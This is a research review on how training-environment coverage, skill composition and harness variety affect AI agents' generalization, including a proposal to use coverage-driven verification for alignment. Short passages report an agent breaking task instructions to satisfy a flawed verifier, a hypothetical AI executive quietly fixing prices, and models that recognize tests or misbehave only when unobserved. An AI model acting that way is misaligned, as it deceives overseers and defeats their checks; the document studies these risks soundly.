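Covering arrays require a list of the factors and their values. Coverage-driven verification is designed for cases where that list is incomplete. Engineers describe the situations a system may face along several dimensions, generate random scenarios, count how many fall into each region of the space those dimensions define, and look for failures and gaps in coverage. According to Foretellix's *When is misalignment just a bug?* (2026), this became the standard method for verifying computer chips and is widely used for the safety of automated vehicles. Yoav Hollander, who wrote the post, helped invent the method and works at Foretellix, so he has both long experience with it and an interest in its success.

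In Foretellix's *Coverage-driven alignment*, Hollander proposes using the method to train models to behave well. He starts from Anthropic's finding that stories and documents about the reasons for good behaviour can work better than demonstrations of it. Developers would map situations that might lead a model to misbehave, using dimensions such as the type of temptation, the agent's role, what it knows and how much is at stake. They would then write training stories for each region of the map and test the model in the same regions.

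Hollander suggests that developers start with single values or with pairs, such as "profit" with "AI chief executive", and randomize everything else, rather than cross every dimension with every other. This suits a learner better than a minimal covering array does, because the learner repeatedly sees the same pair in different contexts. For each pair, the map would record how often it had been tested, compared with a target, and how often the model had failed.

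One of his made-up examples shows why both numbers are necessary. The chief executive tempted by profit fails in 0.5 percent of tests, and an AI researcher tempted by reputation fails in 5.2 percent. The chief executive may not be as safe as the lower failure rate suggests, because tests have reached only 23 percent of their target for that case, against 95 percent for the researcher.

Developers would revise the map as they learned more. If two dimensions interacted strongly, they would cover all combinations of their values. If short-term and long-term profit led to different behaviour, they would split "profit" in two. When a test revealed a failure, such as an AI chief executive quietly fixing prices with a competitor, they would vary the details to see how far the problem extended. They would then train on that whole area and its surroundings, because training only on the failed examples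 might fix only those examples. After release, records of actual use would show which regions needed more attention.

Hollander plans to test the model again after reinforcement learning on long tasks, because that stage could undo the earlier training. If it did, and developers couldn't repair the damage directly, they would have to go back to the version before that stage, fix it, and repeat the reinforcement learning. He suggests splitting the stage into shorter phases to catch problems earlier.

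The proposal is an argument by analogy that no experiment has tested yet. In the version on the Effective Altruism Forum, Foretellix's Hollander calls it "a methodology import argument, not a result" and has less confidence in it for agents trained on long tasks. He thinks sampling can handle the enormous number of states in a long task. He worries more that the number of dimensions keeps growing. An AI chief executive could run a restaurant or a chain of vending machines, with countless strategies for each, and there is no fixed list of what might matter. He considers building a separate map for each kind of business, or organizing the map by type of harm, but he regards the problem as unsolved and perhaps the hardest of all.

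Some failures also come from gaps in the developers' idea of good behaviour. If nobody has thought of price fixing, the map will have no region for it and no check will detect it. Such gaps are obvious once found, but developers can't list them in advance. Hollander recommends reading antitrust cases and accounts of corporate scandals for ideas.

Hollander also distinguishes accidents from deliberate attacks. Failure rates are a good guide to accidents, but they are little use against an opponent who looks for the one case where the defence fails. He expects the method to help with a mostly well-behaved model that goes wrong in unusual situations, which is closer to an accident. A capable model that already has a harmful goal and recognizes tests is closer to a deliberate attacker. Random variation may make tests harder to recognize, but he doesn't think it would defeat such a model.

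### How many factors interact in agent work?

People on both sides of the dispute could accept this arithmetic and still disagree about agents, because the number of environments needed depends on how many factors interact. Suppose, as a guess, that a model must see each combination in ten different environments before it learns the right rule. If each factor has twenty values, a suite needs at least 4,000 environments to cover all pairs, 80,000 for all triples and 1.6 million for all four-way combinations. A suite of 200,000 might cover all triples but couldn't cover every four-way combination.

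The billing case may already involve four parts that affect one another. Whether the agent should send the invoices depends on finance's request, whether the fault is still open, whether this firm's invoices come from the faulty code, and what the operator lets the agent decide alone. All four are ordinary, but a model that already has the concept of a request that would be harmful while a fault is open may treat several of them as one.

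There seems to be no equivalent of the NIST data for agents. To produce such data, researchers would have to collect a large number of agent failures, change one factor at a time, and find the smallest set of conditions that still produces each failure. This is harder with agents than with ordinary programs because the same agent can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next, so researchers would have to repeat each variation many times and compare failure rates.

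Such a study would be easier for competence than for conduct, because a crash or a failed test is obvious, but misconduct on the way to a correct repair may not be. The software data also come from accidental faults. An agent that misbehaved only when it expected to escape notice might judge this from dozens of small cues, and the rule of six factors is no reason to think that testing all six-way combinations would catch it.

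## Do language models recombine skills they have learned?

Language models do recombine skills, but how well depends on whether they practised any combinations in training or only the separate skills. Most of the evidence comes from artificial tasks, because those are the only tasks where researchers can be sure which combinations a model has already seen.

### The SCAN tests

*Generalization without Systematicity* (Lake and Baroni, 2017) introduced SCAN, a set of 20,910 simple commands such as "jump around left twice". A network has to turn each command into the right sequence of actions. The commands use only 13 words, and strict rules determine what each command means.

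After training on a random 4 percent of the commands, a network got about 93 percent of the others right. Lake and Baroni also left out combinations systematically, by showing networks the command "jump" only by itself, along with every combination of "walk", "run" and "look". The best network got only 1.2 percent of the combined "jump" commands right, although "jump twice" works exactly like "walk twice". Accuracy rose to 38 percent with 8 combined "jump" commands in training, and to 88 percent with 32.

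That failure might only mean that the networks hadn't learned what kind of word "jump" was. *Rearranging the Familiar* (Loula, Baroni and Lake, 2018) therefore tested a network on familiar words. The training data included "around left" and "right" many times but never "around right", and the network got 2.5 percent of the commands with that phrase correct. Once training included "around right" with a single verb, the network used the phrase almost perfectly with another verb, so it could transfer the pattern between verbs even though it couldn't build it from its two words. This transfer required the single verb to appear in many different commands. Accuracy was about 70 percent with 64 commands and peaked with 512.

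These were small networks that learned from SCAN alone. A modern language model's pretraining data contains most ordinary words in a great many combinations, so researchers now mainly ask whether models can recombine the skills they learn afterwards, in SFT and reinforcement learning (RL). But Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026), in *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, point out that models capable of superhuman work are still unreliable at solving new problems by combining familiar ones.

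### Practising the parts or the whole

*From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* tests recombination with 24 functions that each change a string of text in a fixed way. In the main experiment, models trained only on chains of three functions. One had SFT alone, and another had SFT followed by RL that rewarded only the correct final string. On new chains of two to eight functions, the model with RL was 40.3 percentage points more accurate on average.

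Most of the benefit was on new combinations. In a related experiment, RL raised accuracy from 83 to 98 percent on familiar chains of three and from 22 to 55 percent on new ones. RL was an extra stage of training, so this comparison can't show that RL teaches more than the same amount of additional SFT would.

Performance on new chains of functions depended heavily on what the model practised during RL. The SFT model solved 4.8 percent of new four-function chains. RL on single functions raised this to 14.8 percent, while training the same SFT model on chains of three instead raised it to 42.6 percent. The researchers also removed a third of the functions from RL. Practising the missing functions one at a time then did little for longer chains, but practising chains that contained them restored much of the lost performance.

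*OMEGA* (2025) found the same weakness in mathematics. After RL on two separate skills, models often solved more than 69 percent of the problems that needed one of them, but they almost always failed to generalize to problems that needed both.

*Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes a more direct comparison, using tasks that involve data structures, which are ways for a program to store information. In a separate-skill task, the model makes one change, such as inserting a 4 into a list. In a composed task, it makes a series of changes and gives the final result, so it has to keep track of the list. One copy of a 4-billion-parameter model had RL on separate-skill tasks, and another had the same number of training steps on composed tasks.

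One copy of a model practised separate skills, and another practised tasks that combined them. The first copy improved at the separate skills but did not reliably improve at composed tasks. The second improved substantially at composed tasks and mostly preserved or improved its separate skills. Its advantage on composed tasks probably wasn't due just to having more practice per example, though each composed task does contain several changes. The gap was largest in tasks where the model had to work along several branches and merge the results. Both copies were nearly perfect at the single steps of those tasks, so they had little to gain from more practice at them. Even so, the score of the copy that had practised only single steps fell to almost zero as the composed tasks got longer.

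He et al. saw the same pattern in a small test of tool use. Training on requests that needed one function call did not generalize well to requests that needed several, while training on several calls worked for both. They also found that models trained with SFT on worked solutions did well on problems of the size they were trained on but much worse on larger ones, where RL held up better. Training on combined skills helped only modestly when a task required a skill that the model had never practised.

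They explain the asymmetry with a bound:

chance of failing a composed task ≤ *C* × error rate on separate steps

*C* is the largest ratio, across all situations that can arise in a composed task, between the average number of times a situation occurs per task and its share of the separate-skill training examples. If the training examples match the mix of situations in a 30-step task exactly, *C* is 30, and an error rate of 1 percent per step allows up to 30 percent of tasks to fail. If one situation occurs once per task on average but in only one training example in a thousand, *C* is at least 1,000, and even an error rate of 0.1 percent allows every task to fail.

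Separate practice at debugging and at answering mail could easily leave the billing agent in that position.

### Making combinations from existing problems

Developers can build combinations from tasks they already have. In *Composition-RL*, Xu, Bai and colleagues (2026) join two mathematics problems by making a number in the second depend on the answer to the first. In their example, the first answer is 7 and the second problem contains the number 1. They call the first answer X, replace the 1 with Y, and state that Y is 6 less than X.

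The verifier checks only the final answer, but a model can rarely get that answer right without solving the first part. Of the attempts Xu and colleagues analysed, 0.43 percent had a correct final answer but a wrong value for X.

They trained models of four sizes on two-part problems and tested them on three-part ones, which were longer than any they had practised.

| Model size (parameters) | Three-part accuracy after RL on ordinary problems | Three-part accuracy after RL on two-part problems |
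|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 40.3% | 69.4% |
| 8 billion | 46.4% | 73.7% |
| 14 billion | 70.1% | 80.4% |
| 30 billion | 58.5% | 78.4% |

Part of this improvement may come from familiarity with the format, since three-part problems are worded like two-part ones. But the training also helped with ordinary problems. With the same number of training problems, the 4-billion-parameter model's average across six standard benchmarks rose from 28.1 to 30.3 percent. Putting two problems side by side without linking them lowered the average to 24.8 percent. Linking them but giving the model the intermediate value left it at 28.0 percent. The model apparently benefited from having to work out the first result and use it.

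The joined problems were also harder. Late in ordinary training, the model solved about 75 percent of the original problems on every attempt, so it no longer learned anything from them. Joining easy problems makes many of them useful for training again. The gain on ordinary benchmarks therefore came partly from training on problems of more suitable difficulty, and not only from recombination.

### Equal length, unequal difficulty

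Some combinations remain harder than others of the same size. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, used RL to train models on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers with arithmetic operations to reach a target. The training puzzles had three or four numbers. After training, the smallest model solved 68 percent of five-number puzzles and 41 percent of six-number puzzles at least once in 32 attempts.

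The models could also produce new patterns. Park and colleagues removed the pattern A ÷ B + C from training, along with every four-number pattern that extended it. The smallest model still learned to use these patterns during RL. It had also produced them before RL, but very rarely for the puzzles that needed them.

However, accuracy depended on how the parts were combined. The table shows how often answers of each shape were correct, among four-number answers whose last operation is a division.

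| Shape of the expression | 1.5 billion parameters | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| two numbers ÷ two numbers | 88% | 85% | 91% |
| three numbers ÷ one number | 77% | 77% | 83% |
| one number ÷ three numbers | 61% | 76% | 80% |

The shapes in the last two rows have the same depth of nested operations, but they differ in when the model has to commit to a choice. To make 24 from 1, 3, 4 and 6, the model can write 6 ÷ (1 − 3 ÷ 4). Because it writes from left to right, it must choose "6 ÷" before it has written the part in brackets that makes this a good choice. Park and colleagues call this a lookahead bottleneck and regard it as a fundamental barrier.

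The weakness may be less fundamental than that, judging by the paper's own figures. The gap between the last two rows shrinks from 16 points in the smallest model to 3 in the largest. With subtraction instead of division, the largest model did slightly better on the supposedly harder shape. Although the weakness lasted through training, it may fade as models grow. The more useful result for developers is that neither the number of steps nor the depth of a task is enough to predict which new combinations a model will get wrong.

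### Letting the harness divide the work

A harness can take over some of the recombining. Zhang and colleagues studied one that keeps a long input outside the model's prompt. The model writes code that cuts the input into pieces and sends them to fresh copies of a model. Each copy gets a short, familiar task, even if the whole job is unlike anything in training.

They trained a model in this harness on short tasks and tested it on versions 2 to 64 times longer. Its scores on the long versions stayed close to its training scores. Without a harness, the same model often earned higher rewards on the short tasks but did much worse on the long ones. Some of what the model learned in the harness also carried over to new subjects, for example from finding texts with a similar writing style to finding similar mathematics problems.

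This works when each copy can reliably do its piece with the information it receives. It fails when the instruction for one stage omits relevant information from another stage, as in the robot's two-container task.

### Skills and habits

RL may also teach a model which of its skills to use. *Select and Improve* (Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman, 2026) studies a small model that does arithmetic with unfamiliar symbols in place of numbers. In some problems, the model gets a starting number and must find the result of several operations, which is easier to do by working forwards. In others, it gets the result and must find the starting number, so working backwards is easier.

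Krishnamurthy and colleagues used SFT to teach one model to work forwards, another to work backwards, and a third to do either at random. All three solved about 80 percent of short problems. After RL on longer problems, the forwards model levelled off at about 60 percent and the backwards model at about 50 percent, but the third reached at least 95 percent because it had learned to match the method to the problem. RL also made the model better at carrying out each method, but the researchers did not see it produce a new method.

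In *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents*, Yao, Pang and colleagues (2026) propose a similar account of agents that work in a computer terminal, the agentic compositional generalization hypothesis. It holds that pretraining and SFT supply single-step skills, such as running a test or installing a package, and that RL mainly shapes habits that extend over many steps, such as looking around before acting, checking the result before stopping, or dropping an approach that keeps failing. In this account, the habits determine which skills the agent uses and in what order.

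If this is right, RL environments needn't cover every kind of work. A developer could teach a broad range of skills through SFT, then use a smaller set of environments to teach habits that are useful almost everywhere.

Two experiments by Yao and colleagues support this. In the first, they compared two SFT collections of about 13,600 transcripts each, one covering a narrow range of skills and the other a wide range. The resulting models had similar scores after SFT, but the one trained on the wider range did substantially better after RL. In the second, they trained a model with RL on only two of eight kinds of terminal work, using about 800 environments. Its success rate across all eight kinds rose from 32.3 to 49.2 percent, compared with 53.9 percent after training on all eight. On data processing, which was not one of the two, it rose from 29.2 to 47.7 percent. But the test tasks came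 from the same collection as the training tasks, so the result provides little evidence about work that differs in other ways.

### What the correlations can show

Yao and colleagues also examined records of the agents' attempts. One statistical model predicted success from 12 habits, and another predicted it from the task's category and which of 60 skills appeared in the attempt. They measured the predictions by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC), which is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen success higher than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1. The habit model's AUC was 0.64 before RL and 0.74 after, while the skill model's was about 0.55 both before and after.

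These figures fit the hypothesis, but they don't show that habits matter more than skills. The skills predictor records whether an agent ran a Python script, for example, but not whether the script was any good, so an agent could fail purely from lack of skill and still have the same list of skills as one that succeeded. Habits may also be effects of success or failure, since an agent that has solved the task has something to check, while one that is stuck tends to repeat itself.

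Yao and colleagues tested this directly with the two habits that individually best predicted success: checking before finishing (AUC 0.632) and avoiding repetition (0.631). They ran RL with a small reward for checking, and separately with a small penalty for repetition. Both changed the habit as intended, but only the penalty noticeably improved performance. The two habits had predicted success almost equally well, so the strength of the correlations did not indicate which habit was worth training.

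They conclude that checking accompanies success without directly causing it. This may be true only of checking as they measured it, because they credited an agent for any read-only command it ran shortly before finishing, even one that listed the files in a folder. Rewarding a careful test of the result might have had a different effect.

### Fewer environments with better verifiers

If RL teaches habits that carry over to other work, a faulty verifier can do damage well beyond its own environment. Yao and colleagues had GPT-5.4 audit 14,399 environments from the TMAX collection, and it found a quality fault in more than 60 percent of them. In about 40 percent, the main fault was a verifier that an agent could satisfy without doing the task.

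One task required a program written entirely in C++. The agent's C++ program kept timing out, so the agent worked out the answer in Python, which the instructions forbade. The verifier checked only that a C++ program existed and that the answer was right, so it gave full reward. Other verifiers rejected good work. One expected 0.664815, but the formula in the instructions gives 0.664799.

The true share of faulty environments may be higher than the audit found. Claude Opus 4.8 judged 120 of the environments without seeing GPT-5.4's verdicts. It agreed on 94 of the 105 that GPT-5.4 had called faulty, but on only 6 of the 15 that GPT-5.4 had called clean.

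Yao and colleagues used this audit to build a training recipe called RIVER. It removes environments with detected faults and those that GPT-5.4 could not solve in two attempts, and it can add the penalty for repetition. About 3,500 environments remain, less than 30 percent of the original collection. The researchers trained models of 2 to 27 billion parameters on these environments and compared them with models trained on all of TMAX. The improvement from RL was 106 percent larger on one terminal benchmark and 30 percent larger on another. The first figure means that RL added about twice as many points, not that the final score doubled.

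The comparison used scores from TMAX's own report, and the two set-ups differed in some details. A more closely controlled comparison used an 8-billion-parameter model that averaged 12.5 percent on four benchmarks after SFT. RL on 3,500 randomly chosen TMAX environments raised this to 17.7 percent, and the full RIVER recipe raised it to 19.4 percent. Better verifiers helped, but training on a random sample of the collection, faults included, was enough to produce three quarters of this model's improvement.

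### How much does a suite have to cover?

Models recombine skills less well when SFT omits some of the basic ones. In *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules*, leaving 4 of the 24 functions out of SFT lowered accuracy after RL from 55 to 36 percent on new three-function chains, even though RL included all 24. A developer therefore has good reason to cover every skill it can identify, and doing so during SFT takes relatively few resources.

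Each skill also has to appear in some combinations, but nowhere near all of them. In the same experiments, models did best on new chains when RL used different combinations from SFT rather than repeating them. For the billing agent, this suggests environments in which something it learns in one job changes what it should do in another. It might learn much the same thing outside billing, for example from a stock error that affects a delivery schedule. How many such environments an agent needs is unknown, and the artificial tasks can't be used to find out, because they involve few skills and their rules never change.

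They also mainly test one kind of combination, in which each step uses the result of the previous one and a mistake usually makes the final answer wrong. The billing agent's two jobs conflict, and it should leave one of its skills unused for now. A model could do very well on chains of functions or linked mathematics problems without having practised holding back a skill in this way.

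## Do agents trained on more environments do better in unfamiliar ones?

Researchers first measured this with video games. In 2018, Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues at OpenAI built CoinRun, a platform game whose levels are generated by a program, so they could train agents on some levels and test them on others. Agents trained on fewer than 4,000 levels did much worse on new levels than on familiar ones, and a noticeable gap remained even at 16,000. The following year OpenAI released Procgen, a set of 16 such games, in some of which agents had to train on as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap. But the levels of one game differ mainly in layout, while the controls, rules and goal stay the same. All three may change when a customer puts an agent to work in a new office.

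### Adding environments

*Agent-World* trained a model with 8 billion parameters on 10, 100, 500, 1,000 and 1,978 environments, and tested each version on four kinds of work from published benchmarks: databases, web search, tool use over several turns, and airline customer service. The average score rose from 18.4 percent with no environments to 38.5 percent with all of them. The largest gains came between 10 and 500 environments, with diminishing gains after that.

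The doubling of the score includes the benefit of learning to use tools at all, as well as any benefit from variety, because the starting figure is for the model before any agent training. Half of the rise comes from web search, where the score went from 7 to 47 percent. The part of the curve from 10 environments upwards is better evidence of the effect of variety, but if the models trained on more environments also practised more tasks, some of that gain comes from the extra practice.

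The number of environments also poorly predicts how well agents perform when suites differ in quality. In *EnvFactory*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models on only 85 environments and report better results than those from earlier suites with about five times as many. On one tool-use benchmark, their 4-billion-parameter model scored 48.5 percent, against 45.0 for a model trained on the EnvScaler suite, which has 191 environments. At 8 billion parameters, the EnvScaler model did better, scoring 51.9 percent against 49.0. Similarly, Yao and colleagues found that terminal agents trained on a filtered suite did better than those trained on the full collection it came from.

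### What to vary

To find out which kind of variety helps, researchers have to change one kind at a time. Szot, Abnar and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Tool-Use Agents via Controllable Environment Synthesis*, did this at Apple with a system called SynthAPI. A language model wrote 64 simulated apps for shopping, music, finance and so on, with 10,472 tools between them. It then wrote tasks for each app, along with a database to work on and a verifier. The researchers generated 458,752 tasks and trained 849 models on different selections, varying four numbers:

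- *A*, the number of apps;
- *T*, the number of task instructions per app;
- *S*, the number of different starting databases for each instruction;
- *D*, the number of batches of data in each database, where the first batch contains what the task needs and the others contain irrelevant records.

The best number of apps depended on the number of training tasks. With 64 to 512 tasks, models did best when all the tasks came from eight apps. From 4,096 tasks upwards, 64 apps were clearly better. Similarly, with few tasks it was best to give each instruction one database, but beyond 4,096 tasks it was better to repeat each instruction with four different databases than to write new instructions. Irrelevant records also helped much more when there were many tasks. A model apparently needs some repetition to learn how to use an app at all, and only then benefits from seeing many apps.

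Szot and colleagues summarized these results in a formula:

predicted score = σ(*c*₀ + *c*₁ × log₂(*A* × *S* × *D*)) × σ(*b*₀ + *b*₁ × log₂ *T*)^ν

The function σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + *e*^−*x*) turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and the other letters are constants fitted separately for each size of model. A score of 0 is the model's level before this training, and 1 is the best result any of the trained models achieved. The first factor sets a ceiling on the score, which rises with the variety of apps and data. The second factor, which depends on the number of instructions per app, determines how close the model gets to that ceiling.

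For the model with 9 billion parameters, the fitted constants give a predicted score of at most 0.67 with eight apps, one database per instruction and two batches of data, however many instructions are added. With 64 apps instead of eight, the maximum is 0.80. For a fixed total of 32,768 tasks, the predicted score is 0.75 with 32 apps, 1,024 instructions per app, one database per instruction and two batches of data. It is 0.83 with 64 apps, 128 instructions per app, four databases per instruction and four batches.

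Models trained on these two selections differed in the predicted direction. On the harder part of AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday tasks in simulated phone apps, the more varied selection raised the success rate from 38.4 to 45.0 percent for the 4-billion-parameter model and from 53.0 to 56.2 percent for the 9-billion-parameter model. It made almost no difference for the largest model, which has 27 billion parameters (73.8 and 74.1 percent).

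The researchers fitted the formula to the three quarters of training runs that used the least computing power, then tested it on the rest. Its predictions were off by 0.029 on average, compared with 0.171 for a formula that used only the total number of tasks. This is good evidence that the mix of tasks matters and not just their number. But the researchers fitted and checked the formula on the same two tests, AppWorld and four new SynthAPI apps, so a developer can't use it to predict how the agent would do in a different kind of work.

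The formula also treats apps, databases and irrelevant records as interchangeable, because it uses only their product. That may be a fair approximation for 8 to 64 apps and up to four databases, but it is unlikely to hold in general, because an agent that has used one app with a thousand databases still hasn't learned how apps differ.

Each SynthAPI task stayed within a single app, and even with 1,024 instructions per app, the tasks used a median of only 51 percent of an app's tools. Yet after training on the full dataset, the 9-billion-parameter model went from 26.4 to 77.0 percent on the harder AppWorld tasks, which involve different apps and often require information from several of them at once. Of the agent studies described here, this one most clearly supports the view that agents can handle new combinations without training on each one.

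That support has three limits. The models learned by SFT from a stronger model's successful attempts, so the result may not hold for agents that learn from rewards. The training tasks had no user who could change their mind or answer a question, and the researchers chose benchmarks where dealing with a user wasn't the main difficulty. They also kept the prompt and the way of finding and calling tools the same in every test as in training, so the tools in AppWorld tasks were new to the models but the harness was familiar.

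More data can also make an agent worse. When Szot and colleagues trained models on an existing collection of 335,000 transcripts, most of them short and simple, the models scored lower than they had before this training in five of eight comparisons.

### From one environment to another

Tests across entirely different environments are harder. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train models in one of five environments, then tested them in all five. The environments were an online store (WebShop), question answering with a search engine (SearchQA), a crafting game (TextCraft), a simulated household (ALFWorld) and a simple grid world (BabyAI). The table shows the 7-billion-parameter model's percentage scores.

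| Trained in | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 28.6 | 31.2 | 33.6 | 26.6 | 67.0 |
| WebShop | 86.5 | 33.3 | 40.8 | 24.1 | 79.2 |
| SearchQA | 47.1 | 46.1 | 35.3 | 16.8 | 80.3 |
| TextCraft | 38.3 | 32.2 | 80.9 | 31.5 | 78.0 |
| ALFWorld | 34.3 | 29.6 | 36.1 | 92.0 | 72.9 |
| BabyAI | 10.3 | 29.4 | 39.3 | 28.1 | 88.8 |

Training raised the model's score by an average of 41 points in the environment it was trained in, but by only 3.4 points in the others. Scores rose in 15 of the 20 transfers to another environment, and some of the gains were large. For example, training on SearchQA raised the WebShop score from 28.6 to 47.1, apparently because the model had learned to search for the key details of a request instead of pasting the whole request into the search bar.

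Skills carried over much better within one environment. A model trained only on the easier WebShop tasks went from 17.4 to 77.5 percent on the harder ones. A developer who tests an agent on new tasks in a familiar environment could therefore greatly overestimate how well it will do in others.

The worst loss in the table is in WebShop, where the score fell from 28.6 to 10.3 percent after training in BabyAI. Xi and colleagues explain that BabyAI lists the available actions at every step, so the model comes to depend on the list and has trouble without it. This explanation is plausible but incomplete. The same training nearly doubled the WebShop score of the smaller 3-billion-parameter model, from 15.3 to 28.4 percent, so a description of the two environments would not have been enough to predict both results.

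A second training environment didn't reliably help either. After practice in TextCraft, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 38.3 percent in WebShop, but further practice in BabyAI lowered this to 23.0. The order also mattered, since training in BabyAI and then SearchQA gave a TextCraft score almost 16 points higher than the reverse order. Training on a mixture of all five environments produced good scores in all five, but left no unfamiliar environment for testing.

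Liu and colleagues found that training in one environment usually lowered scores in others. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model in WebShop, ALFWorld, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, or the simulated laboratory SciWorld. Scores in environments outside the current round of training fell in 16 of 18 comparisons. Training in WebShop lowered the ALFWorld score from 25.8 to 10.8 percent, and training in Sokoban lowered the WebShop score from 34.4 to 15.0 percent.

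The two studies may disagree partly because their models had different training beforehand. Xi and colleagues began with general-purpose models. Liu and colleagues first trained theirs briefly in WebShop because it could hardly do anything there, so its later decline in WebShop was partly a loss of recently learned skills. That doesn't explain why the same model also got worse in ALFWorld, where it had no earlier training. An agent can evidently lose existing skills while it practises something else, and a developer will notice only by testing for them.

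Liu and colleagues also looked for properties of a training environment that limit the harm to performance in other environments. Training on Sokoban or SciWorld, where the agent has to read long descriptions of its situation and make long plans, did the least harm. Training on ALFWorld, which has the shortest descriptions, did the most. Realism didn't seem to matter, since Sokoban is an abstract puzzle and ALFWorld simulates ordinary housework. The researchers acknowledge that four environments are far too few to establish such a pattern, so they tested part of it by experiment.

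They added irrelevant text to what the agent saw in half of its training attempts. In a household task, for example, the agent might read that a monitor in the room was showing a shopping page. In all six comparisons, the added text raised the agent's total score in environments it had not trained in. One version of the model, for instance, scored 25.8 percent in ALFWorld after training on WebShop with the added text, and 17.0 percent after training without it. But in 14 of 15 cases the score was still lower than before training, so the added text mostly reduced the losses.

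Written reasoning was a stronger protection in some cases. When the model trained in ALFWorld without writing down its reasoning, its WebShop score fell to 1.0 percent, compared with 30.5 percent with written reasoning. Its success in ALFWorld didn't consistently depend on written reasoning, and from another starting point it did slightly better without it, at 77 percent against 73. A developer who looked only at the training environment might well have removed the reasoning to save money.

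Covering more environments in SFT helped the model keep its skills in those environments, but may have made it worse at keeping skills from others. Liu and colleagues gave one version of the model a preliminary round of SFT on WebShop, ALFWorld and SciWorld. Reinforcement learning in Sokoban then lowered its WebShop score only from 38.3 to 34.0 percent, a much smaller drop than in the version without this SFT. But the SFT didn't include Sokoban, and reinforcement learning in WebShop cut the model's Sokoban score from 14.1 to 9.0 percent. The version without this SFT stayed at about the same level.

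### Changing the harness

An agent can also face an unfamiliar context even when it knows the task well. MiniMax saw this while training its M2 model in 2025. Its developers began with a Python interpreter, a search engine and a browser, and expected more tools to teach the model to handle ones it hadn't seen. Benchmark scores rose, but performance fell sharply when the developers made a small change, such as swapping the harness.

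They concluded that they had varied only the toolset and neglected everything else that changes between tasks. They then built training data that varied every part of the context, and report that M2 did better than they expected in obscure harnesses they had barely considered. The account comes from the company that sells the model, includes no figures, and doesn't show which of the changes helped.

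Later experiments support the general idea. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes a language model that simulates an environment by writing the responses to an agent's actions. This makes it easy to introduce difficulties that real systems rarely produce. Training with these added difficulties raised scores by 12.3 points on a benchmark of tool servers and by 16.3 points on one of broad web searches, far more than training in the same kind of simulation without them.

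Bai, Song and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test of a changed harness in *Harness Scaling for Generalizable Agentic Reinforcement Learning*. They divided the harness into five parts: the system prompt, the tool interface, the feedback format, the handling of the agent's history, and the working procedure. Each part had three versions, giving 243 possible harnesses. They trained one model on 18 of these, chosen so that every pair of versions from different parts appeared exactly twice, and compared it with a model trained in a single harness. Both models were trained on the same office-style tasks for the same number of updates.

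The table shows average success across three benchmarks for the model with 4 billion parameters.

| Harness in the test | No training | Trained in 1 harness | Trained in 18 harnesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 new combinations of the same parts | 19.3% | 31.1% | 40.9% |
| Claude Code | 24.5% | 28.6% | 37.2% |

Training in one harness helped much less in Claude Code than in the new combinations, and it slightly lowered the Claude Code score on the hardest of the three benchmarks. Training in 18 harnesses helped in both settings. The advantage also appeared with a larger model and with a second training algorithm, though with that algorithm the small model gained only 3.6 points on the new combinations and 2.5 in Claude Code.

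The covering designs that software testers use worked in practice here, since training on about 7 percent of the combinations was enough to improve performance on the others. But the 18 training harnesses contained every pair of versions, so the new combinations had no untrained pairs. The first row of the table therefore shows only that agents can cope with new combinations of three or more familiar parts. The second row is stronger evidence about unfamiliar contexts, because Claude Code is a commercial product with its own prompts, tools and procedures. However, it is only one product, and the tasks were of the kind the model had practised.

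### Ordinary descriptions instead of identifiers

A change in the wording of a request can make agents fail more often. Calendar Gym is an environment in which agents schedule meetings and manage who may see or edit a calendar. Turing's *Evaluating Tool-Using Agents in Production-Oriented Environments with OpenEnv* (2026) reports that agents asked to let Alice use Bob's project calendar succeeded 89 percent of the time when the request contained the calendar's exact identifier, and 41 percent when it described the calendar in ordinary language. Agentic AI Foundation's *Training agents for real-world tasks with OpenEnv* (2026) repeats the result as roughly 90 and 40 percent.

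Some agents took the first calendar that looked right without checking it, and others made up an identifier. Of 500 failed tool calls, 23 percent used the wrong tool, and 51 percent used the right tool with wrong details, such as a missing calendar or a role that didn't exist.

The figures show how much a benchmark can overstate an agent's usefulness if its requests are more precise than real ones. The SynthAPI instructions, for example, were deliberately unambiguous, but a user would more likely tell the billing firm's agent that "some people are getting charged twice" than give it a list of account numbers. The figures don't show that training failed to generalize, because the descriptive request is harder in itself, since the agent has to look up the calendar first, and Turing doesn't name the models or describe their training.

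Developers can train for this. Xu and colleagues rewrite their generated requests to leave out identifiers, skip steps that the agent can infer and add a reasonable amount of ambiguity. This rewriting may be one reason a suite of 85 environments did so well, although their comparison with larger suites can't separate its effect from those of other differences between the suites.

### How unfamiliar were the tests?

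"Unseen" means something different in each of these studies. *PhantomEnvironments* (2026) reports that agents trained to search a fictional world did about as well in a newly generated one, and in another ten times as large. The new worlds shared no facts with the old one, so the agents can't have memorized the answers, but the task was still to answer questions by searching. Szot and colleagues kept the harness and changed the apps, tools and tasks. Bai and colleagues changed the harness but not the kind of task. Both Xi and colleagues and Liu and colleagues changed the goals, observations and available actions together, and they found the smallest gains and the largest losses.

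The more factors the researchers changed at once, the less the training helped. This may not be a general rule, because the studies with the most unfamiliar tests also trained in the fewest environments, usually just one. Nobody has trained agents on a large suite, increasing the number of environments step by step, and tested them on tasks as different from the suite as WebShop is from BabyAI. Until someone does, we can't tell from the data whether a large enough suite would make agents competent almost anywhere or only at work similar to what it contains.

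Model size also makes the results harder to apply. The models in these training experiments had between 2 and 30 billion parameters, and some could hardly do the test tasks before training. Stronger models have less to gain. On the harder AppWorld tasks, SynthAPI's full dataset added 52 points to the 4-billion-parameter model's score but only 20 to the 27-billion-parameter model's, which started at 61.5 percent. A very capable model probably depends less on its training suite for competence and may also lose less from narrow training, but these experiments can't establish either.

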